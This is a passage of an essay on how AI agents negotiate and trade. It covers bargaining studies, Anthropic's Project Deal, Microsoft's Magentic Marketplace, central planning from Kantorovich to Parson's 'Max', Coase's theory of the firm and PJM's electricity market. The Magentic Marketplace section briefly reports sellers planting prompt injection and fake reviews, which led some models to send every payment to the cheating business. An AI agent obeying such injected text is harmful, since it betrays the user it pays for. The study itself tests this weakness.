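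Faster or cheaper communication cannot recover this loss, because the theorem already treats messages as free. A program given each party's strategy and valuation could play out any negotiation, however many offers it involved, so haggling can never beat the best such program. The loss comes from each party's incentive to misstate its valuation, which AI agents have as much as humans do. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, therefore counts private information as a fundamental transaction cost. On that view, transaction costs could remain well above zero even if AI agents made every message free.

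The theorem also applies to a planner that relies on voluntary reports and lets C refuse to take part. The planner can avoid the loss if it has the power to take C's hours without C's consent.

The theorem has limits. If everyone knows that an hour is worth at least 6 to A and at most 5 to C, a fixed price of 5.5 always works. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the theorem also depends on assuming that people value an extra dollar equally however rich they are. Two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects what they will pay strongly enough. This exception seems more likely to help someone selling a house than a firm buying computing time. Adding traders also reduces the problem, as Wilson showed for double auctions, but a negotiation with hundreds of buyers and sellers is becoming a market.

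A neutral program could also read both agents' instructions and work out the deal from the true figures. But if A's principal expected this, it could write 6 in the instructions instead of 9.

### How AI agents haggle

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested bargaining in a setting close to the theorem's. Five models from 2025 negotiated over 600 products in every pairing and both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The buyer and the seller each had a private price limit, and in a third of the cases no worthwhile deal existed. When one did exist, the agents closed between 86% and 98% of deals, depending on the model and its role. This is far more than nine in sixteen, but the conditions were easier. Sellers' limits lay in a narrow band below the lowest past price, while buyers' limits could go above the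 highest, so the buyer's limit was often well above the seller's.

Tough bargaining did not prevent deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, then made concessions. It took 77% of the gain on average and closed 96% of worthwhile deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, took only 24% of the gain and closed the fewest deals. When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed, its pressure led GPT-4.1 to agree to sell at a loss 11.5% of the time.

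Stronger models rarely make that kind of mistake, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). The paper tested nine models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how high demand would be. In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. The weakest models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest never did. The agents took about three rounds, while theory predicts 1.25. If delay reduced the gain by as much as the agents' prompts stated, the captured gain would fall to 66%. The paper treats that figure as a stress test because a round between agents takes only seconds.

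Reaching agreement is easier than finding the best agreement. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally*, gave two agents 100 units of each of two goods to divide between them. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each agent takes all of its favourite good, their combined value is 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300. Agents built on two small Llama models and left to talk freely nearly always agreed, but their deals averaged about 75% of the maximum, no better than an even split. Requiring a set format for offers raised this to between 76% and 84%.

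They also ran an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. The bidder who valued the item most won every time with both models. But although the rules rewarded honest bidding, the winning bid matched the bidder's true value in only one of 30 trials with one model, compared with all 30 with the other. Both models were weak by current standards, so these results provide little evidence about how well a strong agent would find trades across several goods.

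### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the AI company let its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each person's agent then got $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack, the messaging platform the company uses. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting the people they represented.

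Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which of the four it was until the end. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got a participant the same model of snowboard he already owned. People then exchanged the goods in person.

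Anthropic compared prices for the same items across all four markets. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller, and for $38 when Haiku did. These estimates could overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising partners. People's instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what their agents earned or paid.

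The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Project Deal shows that agents can find partners and settle terms for real people with almost no supervision. It did not measure what share of the possible gains the agents achieved, and the traders were colleagues with little reason to cheat.

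### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a less friendly setting. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave each customer an agent that looked for, say, a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating. The agent could search, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. An order was worth nothing to the customer if any required item or amenity was missing. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

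When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Coase's argument assumes that parties will find better deals if they can deal with more people, but these agents often found worse ones.

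A strong preference for the first offer was probably part of the reason. Every model chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but the first proposal still won 60% of the time and the third 13%. When agents choose this way, a business gains more from replying quickly than from charging less. A platform could fix this by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them all together, but that would be close to running an auction.

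The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the AI model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on models from late 2026. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study that measures how much extra a seller can charge AI shoppers by adding a marketing cue, still found a strong bias towards whatever comes first. This suggests that the problem persists, but the study did not test reply speed, so it doesn't show how large the problem is now.

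### Better agents for richer principals

Bargaining could favour the rich if better agents get better terms and cost more. Krier replies that the technology will become cheap for everyone, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues add that software costs almost nothing to copy, so the best agent need not be scarce in the way the best lawyer is. They say an agent could also give someone who buys a house once a decade the experience of someone who deals in houses every day. But they also note that if agents perform better with more computing power, people may spend more on it as the stakes rise, which could still favour the rich.

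Krier suggests helping people who still could not afford a good agent through public provision, modelled on public defenders or Sweden's school vouchers, or through a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. He also expects agents to help poor people act together. Ten thousand residents near a factory, for example, could agree on a single price for accepting more pollution, which would take them months to organise today. He would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of payments.

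Public provision looks like the strongest of these replies. Krier also relies on competition, expecting users to notice when agents serve them badly and quickly abandon them. But in Project Deal, people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. It also isn't always clear which agent to buy. Liang and Xu found that a stronger OpenAI model got slightly better terms than a weaker one against the same opponent, but Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. A public body could test agents as buyers and as sellers against many opponents, which few individuals could do.

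A good agent cannot make up for a lack of money or property, however. Krier concedes that a poor farmer who needs cash now may sell a factory the right to pollute for very little. Krier leaves the initial distribution of rights to existing law and democratic politics. In the running example, C ends up with at least 40 if it owns the ten hours, counting its own use and its share of the gain. If A owns them, C adds only 4 to what A and B could achieve without it, so even the best agent could not get C more than 4.

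## The case for central planning

In a market or a negotiation, each agent looks after its own principal, and a good result for the group depends on their separate choices. A central planner can aim at that result directly. In *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, the law professor Parson (2020) counts this as the planner's main advantage. Because the planner optimises once for everybody, it can allow for effects that separate traders ignore.

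A planner could handle both complications of the ten hours. If C's job needed four hours or none, the planner would compare the possible splits instead of looking for a single price. If C's work slowed A's, it would subtract A's loss from C's gain, without waiting for anyone to propose a deal or work out a surcharge. A centre can also enforce its decisions more easily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that it can cut a participant off from the whole network, while a trading partner can withhold only what it owns.

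### The ten hours as a linear programme

A planner who has the whole table of values can treat the original example as a linear programme, which means finding the largest value of a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the hours of urgent work that the planner assigns to A, B and C, and let *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′ be their hours of less urgent work. The planner maximises

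9*a* + 7*b* + 5*c* + 3*a*′ + 2*b*′ + *c*′

subject to *a* + *b* + *c* + *a*′ + *b*′ + *c*′ ≤ 10, with each of the six quantities between 0 and 4.

The best plan assigns hours to the most valuable uses first. A gets four hours, B gets four and C gets the remaining two, for a total value of 74. One more hour would go to C's urgent work and add 5, and one fewer would reduce the total by 5. The shadow price of an hour is therefore 5, the same as in the auction, although nobody has bought or sold anything.

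The limits on urgent work have shadow prices too. If A had a fifth hour of urgent work, the planner would move an hour from C to A and gain 9 − 5 = 4. An extra hour of urgent work would add 2 for B and nothing for C, because the plan already leaves some of C's urgent work undone. Multiplying each limit by its shadow price gives 10 × 5 = 50 for the computing time, 4 × 4 = 16 for A's urgent work and 4 × 2 = 8 for B's, which add up to 74, the value of the plan. These amounts match the auction, where the seller took 50, A gained 16 and B gained 8.

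Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, lists the conditions that tie a best plan to its prices. Every activity in use breaks even, no activity could make a profit, and anything left over has a price of zero. An hour of A's urgent work yields 9 and uses computing time worth 5 and scarce urgent work worth 4, so it breaks even. An hour of A's less urgent work would yield only 3 and use computing time worth 5, so the plan leaves it out. If thirty hours were available, the agents could use only 24, so the price of an hour would be zero.

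These conditions explain why the plan and the auction produce the same result. At the right price, no agent could do better by choosing for itself than by following the plan. But the price alone doesn't fully determine the allocation, because C is indifferent at a price of 5 and somebody still has to tell it to take two hours.

### Kantorovich's prices without a market

Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, discovered this link between plans and prices in the late 1930s. In 1937 engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust asked him how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines to peel as much as possible while keeping the kinds in fixed proportions. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, explains the solution with two machines and two kinds of wood. The first machine can peel 10 units of either kind. The second can peel 20 units of the first kind or 40 of the second.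 The factory wants equal amounts of both.

Kantorovich started with trial prices and adjusted them. At prices of 5 and 3, the first machine creates more value by peeling the first kind of wood, and the second machine by peeling the second kind. That gives 10 units of the first kind and 40 of the second, so the first is too scarce. Raising its price to 6 means the second machine creates the same value with either kind. It can then split its time equally between them, and the factory gets 20 units of each, the most it can produce in equal amounts. This is much like the seller's search for a price in the auction, but it is done on paper in one office.

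Gardner sums up the discovery as "An optimal plan is inseparable from its prices." For a bad plan, no prices would make each agent want exactly the hours it is given. For example, if a plan gives eight hours to A and two to C, the price must be 3 or less for A to want all eight, but at that price B would want at least four hours, and the plan gives it none.

The result weakens Mises's claim that capital goods can have meaningful prices only if private owners trade them. Kantorovich could price an hour of machine time from the machines' productivity and the mix of wood the factory wanted. The result does much less to answer Hayek, because someone had to supply those figures. In the running example, the planner needs a full report from each agent, including the 9 that A could keep private in the auction, and has to be able to trust those reports.

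The match between plans and prices also depends on the convexity condition from the theorem about small messages. When C needs either four hours or none, an eleventh hour would raise the best total by 7, but losing the tenth would lower it by only 3, so no single number measures what an hour is worth. Koopmans notes that increasing returns to scale, a common source of this problem, undermine competition and make good plans much harder to compute.

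McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies Kantorovich's result to an imagined economy in which AI does all the work and people only consume. Consumers' purchases set the prices of final goods. Goods that consumers never buy, such as engines that go straight into cars, get shadow prices. McAllester shows that production satisfies his condition for the best plan exactly when every process in use breaks even at these prices and no idle process could make a profit. He presents this as support for competing agents, but the equivalence holds in both directions, so a planner could use it just as well. The result also doesn't show how to reach such a plan. The economy would have to keep adjusting production and remeasuring consumer prices, and it could stop at a plan that small changes cannot improve but a large one could.

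Kantorovich wanted some decisions left to local managers. In *Las Matemáticas en Economía* (2007), a Spanish translation of his 1975 Nobel lecture, he says that nobody could centralise such a large economy in every detail. He wanted prices and incentives that would make whatever was good for the whole economy profitable for local managers. Bentzel, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the same prize, credited him with showing that lower-level managers could make production decisions without loss of efficiency if they calculated profits from shadow prices. Kantorovich also said that the hardest stage of building a model was getting the data, which were often wrong or missing because nobody had needed them before.

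The Soviet Union never gave Kantorovich's method a full trial. The state planning agency, Gosplan, told him that its price system needed no reform, and *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) explains that officials distrusted his way of pricing scarcity on ideological grounds. Soviet shortages are therefore weak evidence against planning with shadow prices. But Gardner adds that Kantorovich's followers never solved the information problems that plagued Soviet planning.

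One of Kantorovich's successes shows why defenders of planning want a plan to cover the whole economy. A Leningrad railway-car factory used his method to cut its scrap metal by half. Nearby steel plants had been relying on that scrap, and party officials summoned him for allegedly sabotaging the economy. An economy-wide plan would have accounted for the steel plants' needs, although the factory could also have learned that its scrap was valuable if scrap had had a price.

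*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner scored 0.10 and the basic market 0.31 on a combined measure of shortages, inequality and other failures, where lower is better. Fernández Salguero advises against reading this as support for central planning. The planner knew which industries supplied which, while the market's firms made no use of this information. About 41% of sectors in a typical run also had no firm at all, so the market could hardly have supplied them well.

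### When headquarters should take control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a more careful argument using a model of a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain with two cafés. In the model, whoever owns a café decides how to run it, so central ownership amounts to central planning.

Each of the three parties first puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party what it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined. A manager therefore earns more from effort that would still be useful in a smaller group. In the model, a manager can team up with headquarters but not with the other manager alone.

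Let *v* be the value that a little more effort from a manager adds when the manager works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters controls both cafés and runs them together, this value is multiplied by λ, the *coordination gain*. *Local autonomy*, α, is the share of *v* that a manager who owns a café could achieve without headquarters.

There are six possible joining orders. In two, the manager joins last, and who owns the cafés makes no difference. In one, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three, the manager joins before headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, the last two cases reward extra effort with λ*v*/6, because a manager with no café produces nothing alone. If the managers own the cafés, the reward is *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Managers therefore try harder under central ownership when

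λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. It isn't necessary, because extra effort from headquarters can outweigh some loss of effort by managers.

If managers could achieve only a fifth of *v* without headquarters, α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6. If running the cafés together doubles the value of a manager's effort, λ is 2, which is above the threshold, so central ownership does better. If managers could achieve half of *v* alone, the threshold rises to 2.5, and a λ of 2 no longer guarantees that central ownership does better.

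The ban on managers teaming up rules out the direct deals that Coase relied on, so only headquarters can produce the coordination gain. If AI agents make such deals easy, two managers could capture part of that gain themselves, and the ban would make central ownership look better than it is.

#### What happens when headquarters can own the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection to the model by assuming that a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, which only its manager can own. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is present, the second café stands idle, so there is no coordination gain. Central ownership then does not improve headquarters' incentives and leaves managers with less to fall back on, so under these assumptions the managers should always own the cafés.

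AI reverses this result by letting headquarters record what the managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention systems that learn from transcripts and eye-tracking of experts at work. Once headquarters can own both the cafés and the knowledge needed to run them, the original condition applies again. AI can have this effect without increasing the gain from coordination, because it removes the obstacle that kept headquarters from achieving that gain. The argument depends on how much tacit knowledge AI can capture and whether managers report honestly.

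An AI adviser might also give a café manager expertise that once existed only at headquarters, which could make local control practical where it wasn't before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but still expect centralisation when the cafés depend heavily on one another.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it collects. If it can handle only *K* of *N* cafés, and the cafés are alike, the condition becomes

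λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and α at 0.2, justifying central control takes a coordination gain of about 2.4 if headquarters can handle fifty cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all hundred. Greater processing power can therefore justify central control even if the cafés don't become more dependent on one another.

#### The predictions and the evidence so far

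Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their most direct evidence is for the last prediction. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock and how much of it.

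They also cite rising concentration. In US retail, the four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the corresponding measure has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger, more in sales than in number of employees.

This evidence is consistent with the predictions but is a weak test of them. Nearly all of it predates the AI systems the model is about, and industries can become concentrated for other reasons, such as mergers. A large firm may also leave many decisions to its branches. The histories of Mrs. Fields and Walmart are more persuasive because they show decisions moving to headquarters once it could see what was happening in each store.

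Decentralisation could still be better for several reasons. People may remain better at reading a customer's mood or handling rare cases with little data. A machine on Mars has to act before instructions can arrive from Earth, and on a trading floor a nearby decision-maker can react sooner than a distant one. No contract can foresee every situation, so separate AI agents may need authority to deal with surprises. Competition and privacy law can stop firms from merging or pooling data, and people may insist on a human judge or therapist even if an AI would be more efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of the technical obstacles to centralisation to shrink as AI improves. They also warn that economic centralisation could concentrate political power, a risk their efficiency condition does not include.

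### Three versions of an AI planner

Parson asks what would happen if a planner, which he calls Max, had unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. In this scenario, people still choose what to buy, most goods are still scarce, and firms still employ people.

The first version, Quantity Max, is an old-fashioned central planner. It sends each firm its materials and workers along with an output quota. Parson rejects it even though he assumes its calculations are perfect. If managers have any freedom and can hide some of what they do, they can meet the quota while cutting quality, taking materials for themselves or mistreating workers. Max could give more detailed orders, but the more it specifies, the less reason there is to have managers.

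Price Max sets the price of everything and lets firms choose how much to buy and make. Managers can keep some of the profit, so they have a reason to find cheaper materials and improve their products. But to set the right prices, Max needs the same information about production and preferences that a market would reveal. Parson calls data the weakest link in the scheme.

He therefore prefers Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harmful side effects. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do today, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction. The surcharge on C's hours would be one such tax. Max would also tax away profits that come from market power, which would give firms less reason to seek that power.

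In this version, Max still has to estimate the size of each side effect. Parson suggests using scientific data, surveys and records of behaviour, and argues that Max could at least match the rough estimates governments use now, since it could copy their methods. Traders who know Max will adjust the price might rig the first price, bargain less hard, or never look for a deal that only the subsidy would make worthwhile. Max might then have to calculate some prices independently to check them, which would bring back much of the data problem.

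Under Price Max and Pigovian Max, firms choose their own quantities, so both are price mechanisms. Price Max closely resembles the board Lange proposed in 1936. Parson asked whether AI could run an economy better than markets, and came to prefer a market with a very well-informed tax authority. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* groups Max with other schemes for AI planning and objects that they neglect how property and profit help generate information. This criticism seems much stronger against Quantity Max than against a version that starts from market prices.

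Parson's argument against Quantity Max also depends on managers having their own interests. He thinks AI managers could raise the same problem if they served their firms' interests instead of Max's. The problem should be less serious when a coordinator directs agents that all work for one company, because none of them has a rival principal to serve.

### Ten thousand agents in one company

OpenAI directed such a team in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 its agents solved the Millennium Prize problem about these equations by proving that a smoothly moving fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by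 credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a project in which staff made the top-level decisions centrally. Staff chose the problems and divided the agents into groups that could communicate internally. They asked some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They reassigned agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts.

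OpenAI does not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves. A lead agent may have assigned tasks, or the agents may have chosen their own. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls them autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which fits either possibility. One small clue is that the agents sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work, whereas a single message from each agent to every other would come to almost 100 million. Most agents probably never wrote to most of the others individually, though one message may have reached many readers.

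The project shows that a company can move a very large team from one problem to another by instruction, without making the agents bid for computing time. OpenAI reports no comparison with a team organised as a market, so the project doesn't show that planning worked better than the alternatives. Mathematics also suits a central planner unusually well. All the agents had the same principal, and software could check the finished proof line by line, so nobody had to trust an agent's claim that it was correct. A planner dividing ten hours among A, B and C has no comparable way to check that an hour is worth 9 to A.

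## The case for a mixture of planning and trade

OpenAI used instructions to move its mathematical agents from problem to problem, but it sells access to its models at posted prices and negotiates its large contracts for computing power. Most big companies similarly combine planning, prices and bargaining. One explanation is that none of the three is best for every activity, so each activity tends to end up under whichever method handles it most cheaply.

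### Why firms exist

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. A worker usually changes departments because a manager orders it, whatever has happened to prices. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that the puzzle came partly from Russia. Lenin had said that the Soviet economy would run as one big factory, and many Western economists replied that this was impossible. Yet managers in the West planned production inside some very large factories.

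Coase answered that using the price mechanism has transaction costs, which come from discovering prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange, among other things. In a long contract, a buyer often can't say in advance exactly what it will need. It can instead hire someone who agrees to follow its directions within certain limits, and settle the details later. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main points at the start.

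Directing work within a firm also has costs; otherwise one firm would do everything. As a firm grows, each extra activity becomes harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where resources are worth most. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction itself would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Coase concluded that a competitive economy has an "optimum" amount of planning. Unlike state planning, which is imposed, this planning arises as people voluntarily form firms, and a firm that coordinates badly loses work to someone who does it more cheaply.

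Trade can take place inside a firm as well as between firms. Coase noted that a department store can assign floor space by order or let its departments bid for it. Taxes can also affect whether firms plan or trade. A sales tax falls on a part bought from a supplier but not on the same part made in-house, so it encourages firms to grow even if they are no better at making parts than their suppliers.

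### Whether AI makes firms larger or smaller

Coase wrote that the telephone would tend to enlarge firms by making distant operations cheaper to direct, but would shrink them if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of directing operations. AI could likewise enlarge or shrink firms, depending on which cost it reduces more, as the example of the ten hours of computing time can illustrate.

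Suppose A, B and C belong to three firms that divide ten hours every night. An auction achieves the full value of 74 but costs 6 to run, leaving 68. If the firms merged, a manager could divide the hours by guesswork at a cost of 1. Giving five hours to A, three to B and two to C yields 70, which leaves 69, slightly more than the auction does. If AI then halves the cost of the auction, separate firms do better, with 71. But if AI also lets the manager see what each agent needs, the manager can reach 74 as well, and the merged firm again does better, with 73.

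In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect contracting costs to fall faster in many industries. A common technical standard would let each supplier connect its software once, instead of separately to every other supplier's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig counted the same saving in favour of central control, but suppliers can get it from a shared standard without anyone directing them.

The forecast then depends on Klein and Wieczorek's condition that the cost of checking the work rises less than in proportion to the number of suppliers on a job. This is plausible if the same automatic tests work for many combinations of suppliers. The condition fails if somebody has to work out which pair of suppliers caused each fault, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of suppliers.

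Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also makes large firms easier to run. They think specialists will still win where knowledge changes quickly, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. They expect firms to break up less, and perhaps to merge, where knowledge is stable or production needs a lot of capital. They founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for the kind of business they predict, so they have a stake in the forecast.

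*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect that AI agents would let firms grow larger. Many of the limits on firm size exist because people can pass on only some of what they know and may avoid work when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any motive to shirk. Agents also produce data as they work, which a firm can use to improve every copy it runs. A large firm could then learn a new field once and copy the result to all its divisions, which would weaken the advantage of specialists.

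Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. As the cost of organising many capabilities falls, the economy in the model jumps from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that the effect on welfare is unclear, because a large firm does not always have market power and market power does not always harm consumers.

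The argument about shirking assumes that agents pursue the goals their designers intended. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that nobody can be sure they will, and that advanced agents may be hard to control. They also point out that copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes. A firm with ten thousand copies could therefore repeat an error ten thousand times, which would bring back Coase's second limit on size in a new form.

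In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on their chapter, Bryan (2025) expects either change to be slow. He imagines a car manufacturer whose agent buys a component under a far more detailed contract than a person could write. In principle, this would let the manufacturer buy more of its parts from outside suppliers. But the agent would need information from employees whose careers depend on its choice, and some of them would hide or distort what they know. Someone would also have to sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could fully understand. Bryan compares AI agents to the tractor, which raised farm output only as farms consolidated and suppliers developed new ploughs and grain silos.

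Responsibility is a further reason to keep some work inside an organisation. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that an organisation may have to defend a decision even when an outside agent did the work. If a bank pays an outside agent to assess loans, for example, the agent's supplier may hold the records the bank needs to justify a refusal. Even if the outside agent assesses loans for less, the bank may find it cheaper to defend its decisions when it does the assessments itself.

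There is little direct evidence yet about which cost is falling faster. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending to workforce records for 21,559 US firms. Firms that spent the most on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, while light users showed no significant change. This seems to fit the prediction that firms will get larger, but Coase measured a firm's size by how many transactions it organises internally, and a company can hire more people while also buying more from outside. AI may also not have caused the hiring, since firms that expected to grow may have spent more on it.

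### Electricity: a plan that produces prices

Machines already run mixed systems on a large scale. PJM Interconnection coordinates wholesale electricity in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. The total cost of wholesale power there was $67.04 billion in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 annual state of the market report for PJM* (2026). PJM's administrative fees made up about 0.8% of that total, although generators and buyers also spend money preparing bids.

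Power station owners report what they would charge for each additional amount of electricity, and for the day-ahead market they can add the cost of starting up and the shortest time a plant can run. Buyers submit bids or state fixed needs. A central program then finds the plan with the greatest value to buyers minus cost to generators that stays within transmission limits and leaves a margin for breakdowns. PJM's *Dispatch Signal & Locational Marginal Pricing (LMP)* (2022), a training document, explains that the program also calculates a dispatch rate for each generator, which PJM sends out to direct the plant's output.

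The same calculation gives a shadow price for each place, equal to the cost of delivering one more unit there. Suppose plants in the west can supply 80 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour at $20 each and another 40 at $30, while plants in the east charge $50. Customers in the east want 100 MWh, but the line from the west can carry only 60. The best plan takes 60 from the cheapest western plants and 40 from the east. An extra MWh would cost $20 in the west and $50 in the east, so those are the two shadow prices.

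#### Why trade alone did not work

Electricity spreads over every parallel path in the grid, whatever route a buyer and seller choose, so each deal affects the capacity left for all the others. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the PJM Market Model* (Hogan, 2019) describes how US regulators decided in 1996 to let traders reserve a "contract path" through the grid. The regulators acknowledged the problem, which Hogan had already raised, but preferred an approach the industry knew. Grid operators soon had to cancel scheduled deals to keep lines from overloading.

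PJM kept its central plan but in April 1997 introduced a single price for the whole region, calculated as if the lines had no limits. In the example, that price would be $30, because without the limit the western plants would supply all 100 MWh. The plan would still leave 20 MWh of western capacity idle, even though each unit cost $20 to produce and could apparently sell for $30. Owners of such idle plants began making private deals below the official price on the first hot day with heavy demand in the east. PJM had to honour the deals until they endangered the grid. A year later it switched to local prices. In the example, the western price would then be $20, so the owner of an idle plant would gain nothing by running it.

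Hogan's work shaped this design, and he calls it the only one that supports efficient electricity markets with open access, so he is not neutral. But the 1997 episode supports his main point, that a central plan needed the right prices to make private owners willing to follow it.

#### Private deals alongside the plan

Companies still bargain in this system because they want stable prices over many years. For instance, an eastern plant and its customer can agree on a price of $45. When the local price is $50, the customer pays $50 and the plant pays the customer $5. PJM doesn't need to know that the agreement exists, and the plant still responds to the local price.

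If the plant is in the west, the parties also face a changing gap between two local prices. PJM therefore offers financial transmission rights, which pay the holder that gap. The money comes from the difference between what customers pay and what generators receive. In the example, customers pay $5,000 and generators receive $3,200. The remaining $1,800 exactly covers $30 per MWh on rights for 60 MWh, the capacity of the line. If PJM grants rights for more than the grid can carry, the money runs short. From 2009 to 2014, payments fell to 67% of what the rights promised.

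#### How close this comes to Lange's proposal

Like Lange's planning board, PJM sets prices centrally. But it collects offers and computes prices and quantities together rather than finding prices by trial and error, so it is closer to the computer Lange imagined in 1967. By the definitions used here, the system is both an auction and a central plan, so treating prices and planning as opposites obscures how it works.

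Lange left open where the figures come from. At PJM, private owners supply them, and an owner who asks too much risks leaving a plant idle. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues against Lange that a machine can process data but cannot judge what people would have to give up, because that depends on their preferences. PJM's program leaves that judgement to buyers and sellers. Owners also buy fuel and equipment in ordinary markets, so their costs already depend on prices that PJM did not compute. The case shows that a centre can calculate prices for one good inside a market economy, which is much less than Lange wanted to show.

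Some reports still need checking. Where a generator could exploit a lack of competitors, PJM caps its offer at an engineering estimate of its costs plus a small premium. This estimate is possible because a plant's fuel use can be measured. A planner would find it much harder to estimate what an hour of computing time is worth to A.

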